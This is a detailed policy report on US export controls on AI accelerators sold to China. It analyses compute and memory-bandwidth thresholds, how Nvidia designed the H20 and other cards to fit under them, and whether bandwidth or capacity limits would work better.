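Gao and colleagues found that the H20 suits only some rollouts. Their system, RollArt, uses H800s for updates but divides the rollouts between H20s and H800s by type of task. They compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. In a maths task with few turns and long answers, the H20s took 49 to 79 percent of the time the H800s did. In FrozenLake, a game with 20 to 100 turns, the H800s took as little as 53 percent of the time the H20s did. The agent in FrozenLake has to read new input at every turn, so prefill makes up much more of the work.

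Even in the maths task, one H20 was only 42 to 68 percent as fast as one H800, well below the 95 percent that Yan and colleagues' figures imply.

The table compares the mixed clusters with single-chip-type clusters that cost about the same. In Gao and colleagues' test, updates always ran on H800s, and only the rollout chips changed.

| Test | Model size (billion parameters) | Rollout chips in the mixed cluster | Speed relative to H800s only | Speed relative to H20s only |
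|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 1.5–14 | H20 | 1.31–1.50 | 2.29–2.76 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 7 | H20 | 1.23–1.31 | – |
| Gao and colleagues | 8–32 | 64 H800s and 24 H20s | 1.12–1.37 | 1.30–1.68 |

Gao and colleagues spent only about 12 percent of their mixed cluster's rollout budget on H20s. RollArt can also split a single request, running prefill on H800s and decode on H20s, which made rollouts 3 to 5 percent faster for a dense model and 11 to 21 percent faster for a mixture-of-experts model.

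Separating the stages can also waste chips. *Rollplex* (2026) reports that two pools of 16 chips were slower than 32 shared ones on every dataset tested, because each pool sat idle while the other worked. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the usual saving from separation at 25 to 50 percent, not the three- to fivefold gain engineers often cite. A company with plenty of H800s might therefore gain little from adding H20s.

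Chips other than the H20 can also take over rollouts. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) spreads them over H800s, the Chinese BI-V150 and the A910X, apparently a Huawei Ascend. At the paper's prices, the BI-V150 offers 2.2 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H800, and the A910X 1.7 times as much. The H20 is still the best value of the four on this measure, with three times as much as the H800 at StepFun's rental price. But a ban on H20s would not stop Chinese companies from moving rollouts off their scarce H800s.

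### A larger run on one kind of chip

*Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and the research group XLang Lab, describes reinforcement learning at a larger scale. The model operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It has 397 billion parameters, with 17 billion active for each token. The developers used 512 H200s, half for rollouts and half for updates. A full run of 1,000 updates took about five days, or 61,440 chip-hours. Each update used up to 2,048 rollouts, 16 for each of 128 tasks.

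Half of the chips were therefore doing inference, but they were the same type as the chips doing the updates, so the run does not show that weaker chips would have been enough. On memory bandwidth alone, about 307 H20s would match the 256 H200s that generated rollouts. The real number would probably be higher, because the agent's work looks more like FrozenLake than like long maths answers. On one standard test, the finished agent wrote only about 250 tokens per step and had to process a new screenshot each time.

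### Synthetic data

Developers also use inference to generate training data outside the reinforcement learning loop. For Qwen-CUA, the developers recorded people using software and had a model write the reasoning behind each action. IFP cited synthetic data as one reason to restrict the H20.

This work can suit inference chips even better than rollouts do, because the system doesn't have to copy weights back or wait for the slowest answer. StepFun's theoretical costs imply that an H20 running Qwen3 235B with an 8,000-token context generates about 10.7 million tokens an hour. At that speed, a thousand H20s could generate a trillion tokens in about four days. They would take eight days at half the theoretical speed, which is roughly the speed Ant Group achieved with DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek-V3 would take more than twice as long as Qwen3 235B. These estimates don't measure how much of the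 text would be worth training on.

### What H20s cannot easily replace

Pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of text, still depends on compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in under two months, according to IFP. Matching those H800s would take about 14,000 H20s based on the chips' specifications, or 18,000 if Yan and colleagues' result for small models held at that scale. Chinese companies have enough H20s to do this, but at Yan and colleagues' prices it would cost about three times as much as using H800s.

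Reinforcement learning may also be a small part of total training compute. Qwen-CUA's run used only about 2 percent as many chip-hours as DeepSeek needed for V3. The comparison is crude, since the models differ and the Qwen team trained its agent in several rounds. But using fewer chip-hours for rollouts would have barely reduced the combined total for two such runs.

Separate hardware works best when rollouts and updates overlap, so some rollouts come from older weights. Too much delay can slow or destabilise learning. Zhong and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rollouts one step behind and found almost the same reward curve as without the delay. Gao and colleagues found that allowing a delay of two steps instead of one sped up early progress but slightly slowed later progress. Qwen-CUA's developers allowed delays of up to four steps. A delay of about one step therefore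 seems to do little harm, though the evidence covers only a few models and tasks.

Gholipour and colleagues note that rollout and training software can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, which distorts the update. Differences between chips could cause a related problem. The risk is probably greater when a developer combines Nvidia and Chinese chips than when it combines the H20 and H800, which share a design.

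The tests on mixed hardware used at most a few hundred chips and models of up to 32 billion parameters. They show that H20s can help with training, but don't show how much of China's frontier training depends on those chips. Chinese companies have a practical interest in this research. Ant Group, Alibaba and StepFun all took part in it, and Alibaba has used RollArt for thousands of jobs.

### Tencent and the supercomputer rule

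In April 2025, IFP wrote that Tencent had already put H20s into a data centre where it trained a large model, Hunyuan-Large, and that this very likely broke US rules. IFP's evidence was a software repository in which Tencent mentioned using H20s for training. The repository's instructions cover only fine-tuning, a much smaller job than pretraining, so Tencent may have pretrained the model on other chips.

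The legal question is whether the H20s formed a "supercomputer" under the rule behind the April 2025 H20 decision. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, or 100 quadrillion 64-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. The purpose of the computing doesn't matter, so a site that only generated rollouts would count too.

IFP calculated that training Hunyuan-Large on fewer than about 2,700 H20s, its estimate of the limit, would have taken four to nine months, probably closer to nine. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two months, so IFP inferred that Tencent had probably used more than 2,700.

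This conclusion depends on several assumptions. Tencent did not disclose how long the training took. IFP also counted the H20's speed in TF32, an Nvidia format that calculates with only 19 bits. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed, the limit would be about 4,500 H20s, and training on a cluster below that limit would take two to five months. Training could be faster with 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for V3. Tencent may well have built a cluster above either limit, but the repository and the calculation don't establish that it did, and IFP cites no official finding against the company.

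IFP's argument that buyers would not spread their H20s over hundreds of small sites is convincing for pretraining but less so for rollouts, which Zhong and colleagues generated in a separate data centre with little loss. A company could generate rollouts at several sites with 2,000 H20s each, all below even the lower limit, and update the weights elsewhere.

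## Applying the compute thresholds: total processing performance and performance density

To find out whether a chip needs a licence for China, the exporter calculates one or two figures from the data sheet and the size of the silicon, then compares them with the limits in the regulation. Officials do not have to test the chip. Nvidia can do the same calculation before it designs a chip, and it used the results to design its compliant chips of 2022 and 2023.

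### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) contained the first version of the test. A chip fell under ECCN 3A090 only if its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, came to at least 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions.

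Nvidia's A100, its flagship of 2020, only just met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which multiplied by 16 gives a score of 4,992, and its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the interconnect to 400, left the compute unchanged, and sold the chip in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, whose compute is more than three times the limit, to make the H800. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the H800's interconnect at 300 gigabytes per second rather than the commonly reported 400, but both figures are below the limit.

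Buyers of such chips lost little. In SemiAnalysis's *Wafer Wars*, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) judged that the chips performed almost identically in real AI applications, and reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. A slow interconnect does reduce performance when thousands of chips train one model together, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that DeepSeek made up for much of this on its H800s by reorganising how the chips shared the work.

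CSIS says manufacturers could also get around the limit by selling chips with "configurable" speeds, which the buyer would raise later. But the regulation already covered any chip "programmable to have" the higher speed.

BIS's 600-gigabyte-per-second condition excluded traffic to "volatile memories", a category that includes HBM and other DRAM, so it did not cover the bandwidth that matters most for decode. The A800 reads its memory at up to about 2,000 gigabytes per second and would have far exceeded the threshold if memory traffic had counted.

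### The October 2023 test

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the interconnect condition. A compute score of 4,800 was now enough by itself, so the A800 and H800 both needed licences. The agency says in one reply to commenters that it "retains" the interconnect parameter, but the revised entry has no such limit.

Companies had complained that the 2022 text never defined an "operation", so BIS rewrote the measure of compute and gave it a name:

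total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula for total processing performance multiplies MacTOPS by 2. An exporter can therefore usually calculate total processing performance by multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

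The technical notes settle most of the doubtful cases:

- The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication. The 2022 text also counted outputs, which left it unclear how to treat a chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers but adds up the results in 32 bits.

- If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs add up.
- The exporter must use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.
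- Speeds for sparse matrices, where the chip skips some of the zeros, do not count. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 on that basis, twice the figure that goes into its TPP.

The second measure was new:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories use. Memory dies and logic dies from older, planar processes do not count, so a manufacturer cannot lower the performance density by adding cheap planar dies to the package.

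BIS combined the two measures in four overlapping conditions, two for each tier of 3A090. They amount to this table for data centre chips.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | – | – | – | – |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | – | – | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | – | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

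A dash means that 3A090 does not apply. The table shows that the 1,600 threshold applies only to chips that also have a fairly high performance density, although CSIS describes the 2023 change as a cut in the compute limit from 4,800 to 1,600.

An exporter faced a presumption of denial when selling an upper-tier data centre chip to China. For a lower-tier one, it could use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which it told BIS about the sale in advance and the government had 25 days to object.

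Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from the density limits. Below a TPP of 4,800 they fall outside 3A090, and above it they qualify for the notification procedure. While BIS still used the two-part test, Bill Drexel of the think tank CNAS, quoted in its *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse*, warned that a limit on compute alone would be simpler than balancing compute against interconnect but could catch the graphics cards in gaming computers.

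The exemption leads to some odd distinctions. Patel and his co-authors were surprised that the new rule blocked the L4, a small data centre chip with a TPP of about 1,940. They also wondered whether the RTX 4080 would need a licence. Their figure of 320 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of 2,560, more than the L4's, but it is exempt because Nvidia markets it to gamers.

### How Nvidia fitted the H20, L20 and L2

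A week after BIS announced the 2023 rule, *Wafer Wars* predicted that Nvidia could not design another chip for China around the limits. Patel and colleagues wrote that the density rule would push the company back to something like the V100 of 2017. Sixteen days later, in their article on the H20, L20 and L2, they described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both total processing performance and performance density.

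The H20's TPP is 2,368, and its die measures 814 mm², which gives its performance density:

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20 stays off the list because its TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400. At a TPP of 2,400, the same density would put it in 3A090.b. Below 2,400, the density limit is 3.2, and the H20 is under that too. The H100 has a die of the same size, but its TPP of 15,832 and density of 19.4 are each more than three times the upper-tier limit.

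The L20 and L2 are smaller chips with ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, and each falls just under a different limit. The L20's TPP of 1,912 is well above 1,600, so its density has to stay below 3.2, and it is 3.14. The L2's density of 5.2 would be far too high for a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more, but its TPP is 1,544.

The next table classifies these chips and their closest relatives under the 2023 test. It uses commonly quoted manufacturer's figures, except for the speeds of the H100 and H20.

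| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| A100, A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| L40 | 2,896 | 609 | 4.8 | 3A090.b |
| L4 | 1,940 | 295 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | – |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | – |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | – |

Together, the limits set a maximum TPP for any die area. The maximum is just under 1,600 for dies up to 500 mm², 3.2 times the area in mm² for dies from 500 to 750 mm², and 2,400 for dies from 750 to 1,500 mm². The L2, L20 and H20 fall in the first, second and third ranges respectively, and their TPPs are 96, 98 and 99 percent of the maximum for their size.

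Nvidia made almost all of the cuts to compute. The L2 has about 20 percent less TPP than the L4, and the L20 about 34 percent less than the L40, but memory capacity and bandwidth are the same within each pair. Nvidia cut compute far more in the H20. The rules no longer limited interconnect bandwidth, however, so Nvidia restored it to the full 900 gigabytes per second after having reduced it in the H800.

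The forecast in *Wafer Wars* was nearly right about compute. The V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5, and the H20's TPP is only 18 percent higher. But the H20 has more than four times the V100's memory bandwidth, and the forecast did not account for a chip that combined 2017-level compute with 2023-level memory.

Patel and his co-authors also wrote, incorrectly, that Nvidia could not get under the density limit by adding unused area, because the regulation accounted for that. The definition excludes unused area only if it is on a planar die, so idle circuits on a modern die count in full. The H20 is mostly a large modern die with much of its arithmetic circuitry switched off.

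### Why BIS added performance density

Under a limit on TPP alone, manufacturers could sell smaller chips that together match a restricted one. BIS wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips."

If Nvidia had divided the H100's design into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,979, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4 and it would still fall under 3A090.a. Dividing a die, or joining several in one package, changes TPP but not density.

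The protection does not apply below a TPP of 1,600. Ten L2s have a combined TPP of 15,440, almost as much as an H100, and need no licence. They would be a poor substitute for an H100 in training, because the L2 has no NVLink and the chips would exchange data slowly. However, the test no longer measures how fast chips exchange data.

BIS told one commenter that 3A090 and 4A090, the matching entry for computers, are based on the performance of a single chip, not the combined performance of a server's chips. An eight-chip H20 server has a combined TPP of 18,944, more than a single H100's, but falls outside both entries because none of its chips reaches the limit. Only the separate supercomputer rule uses the combined total.

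Performance density still affects the cost of compute. Advanced silicon is expensive, and matching one H100's processing performance takes 6.7 H20s, with 6.7 times the die area and a similar multiple of boards, cables and packaging. A manufacturer that must keep performance density below 3.2 cannot offer cheap compute simply by using many small dies.

However, the cost to buyers depends on a chip's price rather than its manufacturing cost. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared release prices, some of them estimated, and found that Nvidia's B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. The H200 therefore gave buyers about twice as much compute per dollar as the H20, although the H200's performance density is 6.7 times as high. Nvidia absorbed much of the penalty by charging less for the H20.

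### What the two measures leave out

Neither formula includes memory, so the later 141-gigabyte H20 has the same TPP and performance density as the original, despite its larger and faster memory. According to CSIS, the neglect of memory bandwidth had become the main technical gap in the controls by 2024.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate how far the rules held China back by comparing the TPP of the B300, the best chip in the United States, with that of the H20, the best one Nvidia could export. They find a gap of 23.6 times. TPP does not count memory bandwidth, however, and the B300 has only twice as much as the H20. Their figures also imply that the B300 cost about 4.6 times as much, so the H20 offered roughly 2.3 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

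The density limit may even have encouraged better memory. At the H100's density, the H20 could deliver its compute from a die of about 122 mm², but it needs at least 740 mm² to stay below the 3.2 limit. Adiletta and colleagues point out that memory bandwidth depends on a die's perimeter rather than its area, because each HBM stack needs connections along the edge. A square die of 814 mm² has about 2.6 times the perimeter of one of 122 mm². A manufacturer that has to pay for a large die anyway, and cannot use the extra area for more arithmetic, has a strong reason to surround it with memory.

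Using two dies makes this more extreme. Two dies of the H20's size in one package would have an area of 1,628 mm², and above 1,500 mm² the maximum TPP is 1.6 times the area, or about 2,600. The second die would allow only 8 percent more compute than the limit for a single die, but it would add its own edge for connecting HBM. The October 2023 test would have allowed Nvidia to build a chip with twice the H20's memory bandwidth and about the same compute.

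Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched systematically for designs like these by modelling many chips that comply with the limits and how fast each would run a language model. Compared with a restricted baseline chip, the best designs improved prefill by only 4 percent but decode by 27 percent. The compute limits therefore leave designers much more room to speed up decode than prefill.

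Ning and Wentzlaff also tested how well a regulator could predict a chip's performance from its specifications. Chips with similar theoretical compute varied widely in how fast they ran the model. Adding limits on features of a chip's architecture narrowed the spread by a factor of 42.4 in the best of the combinations they tried. These were simulated designs rather than a sample of what companies would build, but the result is still strong evidence that compute alone is a poor predictor of performance. They suggest that architectural limits could also replace the exemption for chips marketed to gamers, since a regulator could specify a design that runs games well but AI poorly.

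The thresholds also don't account for scaling across chips. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* describes how Chinese builders accept lower density and worse power efficiency and compensate with more hardware. Density limits make that strategy more expensive but don't prevent it. Its success depends largely on the interconnect between chips, which BIS had just stopped counting toward the thresholds.

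The 2023 text may have opened another gap, because it covers only chips with digital processing units, while the 2022 entry included formulas for analogue circuits. Patel and his co-authors thought the controls might push Chinese designers towards analogue and other unusual hardware, although none of it yet showed promise for language models.

### The case for counting compute

Gupta (2024) calls limiting chips by performance thresholds "deeply flawed" and compares it to whack-a-mole. As part of his evidence, he says the H20 has three quarters of the H100's performance. That figure is far too high, whether performance means TPP or measured decode speed on DeepSeek's models, and the correct figures make the threshold look better than he suggests.

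Compute is still the main limit on pretraining, on prefill and on serving many users at once with short contexts. The 2023 limits made large training runs slower and more expensive, so the H20 is a failure of the threshold only if the goal was also to limit inference.

Compute was also a better proxy for a chip's overall usefulness when BIS chose it. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) criticises the major chip companies for selling one general design for both prefill and decode for years. This practice helped regulators, because while every good AI chip had plenty of compute and memory bandwidth, a limit on one also restricted the other. The thresholds themselves weakened that link by giving Nvidia a reason to build a chip with little compute and fast memory, which it was unlikely to design for American customers.

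The most practical argument is that anyone can check the figure. An exporter can calculate it by multiplying numbers from a data sheet, and BIS can repeat the calculation in a minute. The result does not depend on the model, batch size or software quality, all of which can change a measured speed severalfold. A company also knows whether a product will need a licence before it spends money on the design.

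That certainty helps companies design chips up to the limit, which officials resented. In December 2023, weeks after news of the H20, Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day", according to CSIS. The H20 needed no licence for another 16 months, and even then BIS did not change the thresholds.

Performance density is harder to check than TPP because data sheets seldom give the die area. Whoever checks it must get the area from the manufacturer or open a chip and measure it, and must also know which process was used to make each die.

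For chips from a contract factory, even TPP can be hard to establish. The factory knows the chip's area and process, but it may never see a data sheet, and a dishonest customer can lie about what the chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this with a January 2025 rule, which it amended a month later in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, a factory can overcome the presumption that its advanced chips fall under 3A090.a only if an approved designer or packaging company vouches for them, or if the packaging takes place outside China and the other restricted countries and someone attests to the number of transistors. A transistor count is a crude substitute for TPP, but a factory or packaging company can establish it without relying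 on the customer's claims.

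## Adding memory bandwidth or capacity to the threshold

When BIS restricted the H20, it left the 2023 compute thresholds unchanged. It added memory bandwidth limits for finished chips through private letters to chip makers in April 2025 and a licensing policy in January 2026. The letters reportedly set a limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second, while the policy sets one of 6,500. A chip like the H20, at 4,000, exceeds the limit in the letters but is well below the one in the policy.

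### The April 2025 letters

On 9 April 2025, Nvidia learned that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched its bandwidth. In a filing, Nvidia said the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That reason is a poor fit for a bandwidth threshold, because BIS's definition of a supercomputer does not include memory bandwidth.

Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 and that Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments, about as much as its H20 sales that quarter.

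The numbers came out through Intel. According to The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, which relays a Financial Times report, Intel told Chinese customers that a chip would need a licence if it reached any of three limits:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second of total DRAM bandwidth
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two added together

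TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) gives the same figures but draws on the same newspaper report, so it does not confirm them independently.

Intel had planned something similar to Nvidia's H20. TweakTown's *Intel rumored to launch cut-down AI chips for China* describes versions of Intel's Gaudi 3 chip that would keep all 128 gigabytes of HBM and 3.7 terabytes per second of bandwidth but cut 16-bit compute from 1,835 trillion operations per second to no more than 150. TweakTown attributes the cut to a TPP limit of 4,800, but 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives a TPP of 2,400, the limit Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under.

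Intel's figures do not match Nvidia's description. A limit at the H20's memory bandwidth would be 4,000 gigabytes per second, almost three times the figure Intel gave its customers. The limits could differ because each letter binds only the company that receives it, or Nvidia may have described its letter loosely. The cards Nvidia has designed since then suggest it is designing to the lower limit.

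The combined limit restricts some designs that would pass the other two limits. A chip with 1,390 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth must keep its input and output bandwidth below 310 gigabytes per second. That is enough for an ordinary server connection, which uses about 128, but far less than the H20's 900. The chip can therefore work alone or in small groups, but it will exchange data slowly when many chips run one large model.

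### Nvidia's cards just below the limit

The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation card that Nvidia introduced in September 2026. *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) lists 84 gigabytes of GDDR7 memory and 1,398 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which is 2 gigabytes per second below the reported limit. The card has as many processing cores as the RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card, whose memory bandwidth is commonly given as 1,792 gigabytes per second.

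The limit is very probably the reason the RTX Pro 5500 is listed at 1,398 gigabytes per second. Nvidia (2025) lists 1,344 gigabytes per second for the ordinary RTX Pro 5000, which reads memory over 384 data lines, or 3.5 gigabytes per second per line. A partner company lists 416 lines for the RTX Pro 5500, which would deliver 1,456 gigabytes per second at the same speed per line. Lilly suspects that 416 may be a misprint for 448, which would deliver 1,568. Either way, Nvidia runs the memory of the RTX Pro 5500 more slowly than that of the less powerful RTX Pro 5000. Press reports in 2025 also gave 1,398 for the RTX Pro 6000D, the earlier cut-down card for China.

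Chinese companies want the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies ordered more than three million cards at about $11,400 each. Nvidia will deliver only a small part of these orders. One of Reuters' sources expected 5 to 10 percent, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* gives a lower figure.

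The roofline model gives a rough estimate of what these buyers lose to the bandwidth limit. Running a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight, one card can hold 10 requests of 4,000 tokens each and takes about 60 milliseconds per step. It therefore generates about 170 tokens per second, compared with 800 for an H20. But a workstation card stays outside 3A090 up to a TPP of 4,800, twice the H20's. If Nvidia used the full allowance, the card would process prompts twice as fast as an H20. With 3,600-token prompts and 500-token answers, it would finish about 60 percent as much work as an H20.

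The April limit therefore reduces the decode speed of the chips Chinese buyers can get by a large share, and their usefulness by a smaller one. It also pushes buyers towards cards with more compute, the opposite of the 2023 thresholds' effect.

### The January 2026 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of a chip for China if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). A chip that reaches either limit stays under a presumption of denial. If the April letters still apply, there are now three bands for memory bandwidth. Below 1,400 GB/s, a chip doesn't need a licence because of its bandwidth. From 1,400 GB/s up to 6,500 GB/s, it needs a licence but may qualify for case-by-case review. At 6,500 GB/s or more, BIS will normally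 refuse a licence.

BIS built the TPP and memory bandwidth limits around two products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has about three quarters of the permitted TPP and bandwidth, while the MI325X has over 99 percent of the permitted TPP and 92 percent of the permitted bandwidth. BIS did not explain why it set the bandwidth limit at 6,500 GB/s. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the US think tank IAPS, interprets both limits as proxies for the ability to train advanced models. That is a natural reading of the TPP limit, but memory bandwidth is a better guide to a chip's performance in decode and reinforcement learning rollouts than in pretraining.

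Del Sozzo and colleagues found a 23.6-fold compute gap between the B300 and the H20. The gap shrank to 3.54-fold once the H200 replaced the H20 as the best chip open to China. The gap in memory bandwidth shrank much less, from 2-fold to 1.67-fold.

So far the bandwidth limit has made no difference, because the only chip in this report's main comparison that exceeds it, the B300, also exceeds the TPP limit. The bandwidth limit guards against designs that do not yet exist, such as a two-die H20 with 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which the 2023 thresholds would have allowed. Other conditions would probably stop that chip anyway. BIS's summary restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States. The amended regulation does not repeat this restriction, but it caps a model's exports to China at half its American sales, so a model with no American sales could not be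 exported there.

BIS defines total DRAM bandwidth as the bandwidth between the chip and all its DRAM, whether that memory is in the same package, like HBM, or elsewhere on the board, like GDDR. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the limit by moving memory out of the package. But DRAM that the chip reaches over an interconnect does not count if the manufacturer includes that traffic in the chip's interconnect bandwidth, which the January test does not limit. A manufacturer could use this exception to attach fast memory through the chip's external links. The reported April limits would cover such a design, because one of them applies to the sum of DRAM and interconnect bandwidth.

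Before export, an independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment to confirm that TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the DRAM in the package are at or below the figures in the application. BIS collects the figures for interconnect bandwidth and DRAM capacity but doesn't limit either.

To determine a chip's memory bandwidth, a laboratory has to count the data lines and multiply by the memory parts' rating, which it also has to check. A speed test would not be enough, because it can give too low a figure. In Liu's tests, H20s reached 81 percent of their advertised bandwidth when copying data. At that rate, a chip with the B300's 8,000 gigabytes per second would measure 6,480 and seem to pass. The laboratory should also find out whether the owner can raise the memory's clock speed later. Unlike the interconnect limit of October 2022, the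 January 2026 definition of DRAM bandwidth does not mention chips that can be reprogrammed to run faster.

The government also used bandwidth to define a tariff. A presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026 put a 25 percent duty on imported chips that fall in either of two narrow ranges. The first covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and DRAM bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which fits the H200. The second covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and DRAM bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second, which fits the MI325X. IAPS infers that the administration means to approve only those two chips.

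The tariff uses memory bandwidth to identify a product rather than to rank it. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 and falls outside the tariff only because its memory is slower. Nvidia pays the tariff on H200s bound for China because they have to enter the United States for inspection.

### Bandwidth as the only limit

A limit on memory bandwidth alone would cover the H20 more directly than any compute limit could, but the threshold is hard to choose. A limit of 4,000 gigabytes per second would cover the H20 but exempt the H100, which is far better for training and for serving DeepSeek's models. To cover the H100 as well, the limit would have to be 3,350 gigabytes per second or lower.

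At the reported April level of 1,400 GB/s, the rule covers products that are not bought for large AI clusters. The RTX 5090 exceeds that level, and so would Venice, a general-purpose server processor for which AMD has advertised 1.6 terabytes per second. BIS could exempt such products by adding a minimum TPP, but designers could then build chips just below it. If the minimum were 1,600, Nvidia could exempt the H20 by cutting its compute by a third, without changing its memory. The chip would then become compute-limited at a batch size of about 25 instead of 37, which would make little difference to a small private installation.

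Buyers can also get around a per-chip limit by buying more chips. Three RTX Pro 5500s have slightly more combined bandwidth than one H20. The 2023 rules use performance density to make small chips costly as substitutes for large ones, but the reported bandwidth limits have no equivalent. The slow connection between the cards partly makes up for this by making them a much worse substitute for models of DeepSeek's size, but it matters very little for a model that fits on a single card.

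### Joining bandwidth to compute

Whether a rule catches chips that reach both the TPP and bandwidth limits ("and") or either one ("or") matters more than small changes in the limits. The table applies three rules to the chips in this report's main comparison, using the existing TPP limit of 4,800 and a bandwidth limit of 4,000 gigabytes per second. A chip exactly at a limit counts as reaching it. The table includes Huawei's chips for comparison, though American licensing does not restrict them in China.

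| Chip | Bandwidth alone | TPP or bandwidth | TPP and bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, H800 | – | Caught | – |
| Nvidia H20 | Caught | Caught | – |
| Nvidia H200 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| AMD MI325X | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Nvidia B300 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | – | Caught | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Caught | Caught | Caught |

An "and" rule, which controls only chips that exceed both the compute and memory thresholds, misses the H100 and the H20 because each exceeds only one. It also repeats the mistake of the October 2022 controls, whose two-part test Nvidia escaped by slowing only the interconnect. Its one advantage is that it spares ordinary products, such as gaming cards with plenty of compute and server processors with fast memory.

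The "or" rule catches all eight chips. To avoid it, a manufacturer has to weaken both properties, which makes the chip poor at training and at most decode. The rule also covers every harmless product that either limit would catch by itself, which is a good reason to set the bandwidth limit well above 1,400. A limit of 4,000 would affect almost nothing outside data centres.

Even so, the H20 and the 950DT are exactly at the bandwidth limit. Nvidia could comply by selling the H20 at 3,999 gigabytes per second, a difference no customer would notice. A limit meant to stop a particular chip should be far enough below that chip's bandwidth that a compliant version would perform much worse. The reported limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second is low enough, since it allows only about a third of the H20's bandwidth.

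### Capacity

A memory capacity limit of 90 gigabytes would cover the H20, which has 96 gigabytes, but not the H100, which has 80, or the RTX Pro 5500, which has 84.

To avoid catching ordinary servers, which hold terabytes of DRAM, a capacity threshold would have to count only memory in the same package as the processor. This would exempt every GDDR card but still catch some desktop computers. Apple, for example, has sold its M3 Ultra processor with up to 512 gigabytes of memory in the package. It can hold a very large model but runs it slowly, because its bandwidth is only about 0.8 terabytes per second.

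Capacity is the easiest property to verify. A laboratory can count the memory parts, read their markings and fill the memory with test data. But a capacity limit is also fairly easy to get around. Chinese workshops have doubled the memory of RTX 4090 gaming cards from 24 to 48 gigabytes by replacing the memory chips, though they cannot readily do this with HBM stacks inside a sealed package. Developers can also store a model's weights at lower precision so that they take up less memory.

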